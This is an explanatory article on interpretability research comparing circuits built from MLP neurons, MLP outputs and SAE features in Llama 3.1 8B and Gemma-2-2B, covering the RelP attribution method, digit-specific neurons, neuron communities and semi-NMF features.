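The main experiment uses a benchmark that other researchers built to study circuits of SAE features. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" and "The parents". The benchmark has four sentence templates, some of which put a second noun between the subject and the verb. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 new pairs to test it.

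They gave every unit an attribution score, which estimates its effect on the choice of verb, and put the highest-scoring units in the circuit. They first calculated the scores with integrated gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other, averages the gradient of m over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation.

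Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons used the outputs, which made neurons look far worse than they were. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

### How RelP assigns credit

A better attribution method, RelP (relevance patching), closed the remaining gap. The gradient at one point can be a poor guide to what happens after a large change, because the model's nonlinear steps bend. Integrated gradients deals with this by sampling many points, while RelP replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result for the sentence at hand:

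1. Run the model on the sentence as usual and record all its activations.
2. Hold three things fixed at their recorded values: the number that each normalising step divides by, the share of attention that each token receives, and the part of the Swish function that bends. Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP treats that number as a constant.
3. Work backwards from m to find its gradient with respect to each neuron in this simplified model.
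4. Halve the gradient wherever it passes through the product in a gated MLP.
5. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations in the two sentences, and average over the training pairs.

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's gate input is 4, its up factor is 3 and the fixed Swish multiplier is 0.5, so its activation is 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to the gate input is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which gives the gate a credit of 1.5 × 4 = 6. The up factor also gets 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6. The total credit is 12, twice the activation, and halving it gives 6.

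RelP needs one backward pass through the model, whereas integrated gradients took ten in these experiments. RelP leaves out some real effects, such as a neuron changing where a later head attends. This can only worsen the choice of circuit, because Arora and colleagues picked the neurons using the simplified model but tested them in the original.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so these circuits use fewer than one in 2,000. A neuron that appears in a circuit at two positions in a sentence counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons can be even lower. For instance, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three positions in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars".

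Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers didn't supply matching pairs, and when they set ablated units to zero instead of the average. In Gemma-2-2B, neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did, and came close to the SAE features.

### Does the privileged basis explain the small circuits?

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons give smaller circuits than MLP outputs because the nonlinearity makes neurons a privileged basis. But activations and outputs also differ in other ways. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates, and the down-projection D maps the activations to the outputs.

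For a gradient score of this kind, the difference in position changes how a layer's total score is divided among the units, but not the total. Let e be the gradient of m with respect to the layer's output, Δh the change in its neuron activations between the two sentences, and D the down-projection matrix. The output coordinates' scores add up to e · (DΔh), which equals (Dᵀe) · Δh, the sum of the neurons' scores.

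A circuit can be small when a few units have most of the total score, and that depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the activations of two neurons change by (4, 0) and the gradient is (1, 0). Each neuron's score is its change times its gradient, so the scores are 4 and 0, and one neuron is enough. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the change becomes (2.83, 2.83) and the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). Each new coordinate then has a score of 2, and the circuit needs both.

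Arora and colleagues found that the scores of MLP activations have heavier tails than the scores of outputs. The highest-scoring neurons are spread fairly evenly through the model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates are mostly in the last two layers.

The difference in width is a more serious concern, because it may account for some of the neurons' advantage over the outputs. Each of the 14,336 neurons can add a different vector to a stream that has only 4,096 dimensions, so training can give neurons more output directions than the stream has axes. An SAE also offers this larger choice. Extra coordinates don't make scores uneven by themselves, since dividing a fixed total among more units normally leaves less for each.

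A researcher could separate these explanations by applying a random rotation to each layer's activations, treating the rotated coordinates as the units, and repeating the experiment. Only the axes would differ, because the width and position would stay the same and there would be no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues don't report this control. Their comparison shows that neurons outperform the output coordinates, which are a weak baseline because the architecture makes them arbitrary.

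Even if rotation made the circuits much larger, the cause could be the Adam optimizer rather than the nonlinearity. Telling them apart would require changing one of the two, retraining the model and checking whether the small circuits disappeared.

### How fair was the comparison with SAEs?

Arora and colleagues included an SAE's reconstruction error in a circuit as a single unit if its score was high enough, so a circuit of SAE features can look small while leaving an important part unexplained. Neurons matched the SAE features without an error term, which counts in their favour.

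SAE features also depend on training choices. A larger SAE may split one feature of a smaller SAE into several narrower ones, so the number of units in a circuit partly depends on how finely the SAE divides a concept. In practice this didn't affect the comparison much, since SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features gave circuits of similar size in Gemma-2-2B.

The experiment covers only one kind of learned feature, from SAEs trained to reconstruct MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream. Transcoders, which learn to imitate what an MLP computes, might do better because they model the same step that the neurons perform. The comparison also omits SAEs trained on the MLP activations themselves, which would be the most direct test of whether learned directions improve on the neuron axes.

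Choosing a verb form is also an easy case, because the two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical property and the model uses that property constantly. A model might well encode number agreement in a few neurons and still spread rarer or more complicated information over thousands.

### From Dallas to Austin

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues looked for a two-step chain of reasoning among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify Texas and then Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced this chain in another model, using features from a transcoder that spans several layers.

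The researchers used RelP to find 257 neurons with high scores for this question, then picked out 23 by hand after reading automatically generated descriptions of them. These 23 fell into the same six groups as in the earlier study: Dallas, Texas, states in general, capitals in general, saying a capital, and saying Austin.

Each group was tested by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. The exception was the group for states in general.

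They also tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind. By scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. This is good evidence that a single neuron can control a recognisable step. The neuron seems to control the kind of answer the model gives, though, since a model that answers "Texas" has still placed Dallas in the right state.

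Removing the fact itself is probably harder. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

Selecting the neurons by hand weakens the result for the six groups. The researchers knew which groups they were looking for, chose neurons whose descriptions fitted, and picked a multiplier for each group. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, and the six groups don't explain what those neurons do. Steering random groups of the same size from those 234 would show how much the selection mattered.

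The researchers also left out 12 neurons because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many positions. These neurons may still be essential to the answer, but they reveal little about capitals. Independent work by Shilov and colleagues supports this decision. They examined six layers of the base version of the same model and set aside four neurons that are important on a large share of all texts, three of which are among the 12.

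### Neurons that stand for one value

Arora and colleagues used the same method to find neurons with very specific roles in adding numbers. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, they looked for a neuron whose attribution score was reliably higher or lower for sums ending in that digit, and they found at least one for each of the ten digits. The best neuron for the digit 1 separated sums ending in 1 from the others almost perfectly.

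To guard against chance matches, they searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers, such as 3 or 7, which should not help with decimal addition. They found none. They did find one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, properties that depend only on the last digit.

The automatic descriptions did not capture these roles. One neuron is important when the answer ends in 7, but its description was about year formats in texts on US presidents and history. As with the "John" neuron, the texts that activate a neuron can be a poor guide to what it does.

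These neurons help explain a later result that at first seems to count against neuron circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a task's circuit stays the same across examples and whether it is specific to that task. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

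The table compares circuits of neurons with circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs. Reuse is the share of a typical example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the drop from ablating another task's circuit, in percentage points.

| Units | Attribution method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
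| Heads and whole MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Whole MLPs are too coarse to distinguish tasks, because every task uses nearly all the same ones. Neurons distinguish tasks well, but few of them recur across examples of the same task. One exception was a task in which the model completes a sentence with one of two names, where ablating the neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy, perhaps because attention heads mostly determine which name is correct.

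The low reuse is consistent with the small circuits for verb agreement. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so the top 10% is at least about 23,000 neurons, and 4% of that is about 900. The 200 neurons that were enough for choosing a verb would easily fit into a shared core of that size.

We should also expect low reuse if neurons stand for particular values. A neuron for sums ending in 7 matters for about one sum in ten, so it can't appear in half of the examples, however important it is for those sums. Similarly, a question about volcanoes and one about photosynthesis should draw on different neurons. Li and Subramani conclude that neurons are too fine-grained to describe a task as a whole. We can describe a model's addition as tracking the last digit of the sum, but that variable corresponds to a set of neurons rather than a single one.

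SAE features didn't solve this problem. Li and Subramani tried them in one model, Gemma-2-2B, where they were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about as specific.

### Why fewer units aren't always better units

If size were the only criterion, directions chosen for a particular task would often be the best units. In the exclusive-or network described earlier, one direction replaced two neurons. Neurons and SAE features can be compared fairly on size because neither is chosen for the task. A small circuit of neurons therefore shows that the information for a task isn't spread across the whole layer. This is evidence against the view that neurons are hopeless units, and it supports Cammarata's view that researchers can study them directly.

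But a small circuit may not be the only one that works for a task. Li and Subramani found that integrated gradients and RelP chose quite different neurons for the same task. On average, only 16% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of the two circuits appeared in both. If each circuit had 1,000 neurons, they would share about 280. Some of this disagreement must come from errors in the attribution scores, but a model with redundant parts can also have several circuits that work.

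Counting neurons also leaves out the connections between them. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping the neurons.

A neuron in a faithful circuit may also be hard to describe. The highest-scoring neuron for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The neuron clearly affects the verb, but "singular" is at best a partial label for it.

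Single neurons may therefore sometimes be too coarse as units of explanation. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into several "channels", each linked to its own set of words. In two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it, descriptions of these channels scored 0.46–0.47 on faithfulness, a term the paper applies to descriptions rather than circuits. A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the 50 words most closely linked to the neuron and sets them aside, scored 0.10.

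### Groups of neurons that work together

Most circuit studies start from a task that a person has chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead searched for groups of neurons that keep appearing together, and only afterwards asked what they do:

1. For each of about 10 million texts, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five neurons with the largest scores, positive or negative, in each layer.
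2. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. An algorithm divided this network of links into groups, which they call communities. They kept those with up to 128 neurons.
4. They tested each community on new texts. Removing it had to change the model's prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction almost unchanged.

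Step 4 is close to a test of completeness and faithfulness, except that it applies to one text at a time and may cover only some of the model's layers.

The score in step 1 made a large difference. In a smaller run, communities found using this score explained at least one layer's contribution on 9.9% of texts. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation size alone, the figure was about 2.7%, no better than the 2.9% they got by shuffling neurons between communities. A strong activation seems to be a poor sign that a neuron matters to a prediction, which is a reason for caution about studies that select neurons this way.

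The six-neuron community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" passes the tests easily. The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping only those six and four always-important ones, out of 86,016 neurons in the same layers, gave 0.053.

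The strongest of the six neurons recovers most of the effect by itself, but the group can also do without it. Shilov and colleagues compare this to redundant voting. A circuit containing only the strongest neuron would be fairly faithful but far from complete, which is the problem that completeness is meant to detect. Because of the redundancy, the group is also a more proportionate cause to cite than any one of its neurons. Other communities work differently. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

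The communities are best at explaining simple, common patterns. Of the communities the researchers classified, about 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", another 20% suppress particular words, and only about 4% retrieve facts or compute something. The share of texts explained falls from 10.3% to 3.3% if one community has to account for at least 12 layers. The search covers only the last position in each text and, at each setting, puts a neuron in only one community, so it must miss some mechanisms.

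Learned directions can also be used to find small groups of neurons. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn which directions carry out addition, then picked 28 neurons in one layer whose output vectors lay along them. Shilov and colleagues checked their own scores for the same model against this set, and the 40 neurons with the highest scores on addition problems included 17 of the 28. In this case, the directions and the neurons seem to describe the same mechanism.

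### Building features out of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, combine the two kinds of unit deliberately. They put a layer's activations into a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature and lists how much each neuron contributes to it. Each column of Y lists how strongly each feature is present on one token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so the method has to build a token's activations by adding features. It also sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero, so each feature is a limited group of neurons. Multiplying a feature by the down-projection gives the vector it adds to the residual stream.

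Shafran and colleagues amplified these features while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B continued the phrase "I think that". A language model then rated how well the continuations expressed the intended concept and how fluent they were. The neuron groups did better than SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples, a method with the advantage that the concept is given in advance. The neuron groups were about as good as publicly available SAEs at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

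They also did better than small SAEs trained on the same MLP activations. The circuit experiments lacked this comparison, but it isn't a strong test, because SAEs of that size were hard to train and many of their features in Gemma never became active. The experiments used fewer than 500 features per layer, and they compared groups of neurons with learned directions rather than with single neurons. The method has some reconstruction error because ZY only approximates A, although Arora and colleagues list it among methods without such error.

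The most informative result about granularity comes from the features for the seven days of the week, which shared a core set of neurons, though each also had neurons that the others didn't. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised Tuesday's logit by 0.5 and lowered every other day's by at least 2.2. The separation wasn't perfect, since amplifying Thursday's own neurons also raised Wednesday's logit slightly.

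The right group of neurons therefore depends on the question, even within one layer. The core neurons explain why the model is about to name a day, while the neurons specific to Tuesday explain why it favours Tuesday over Wednesday.
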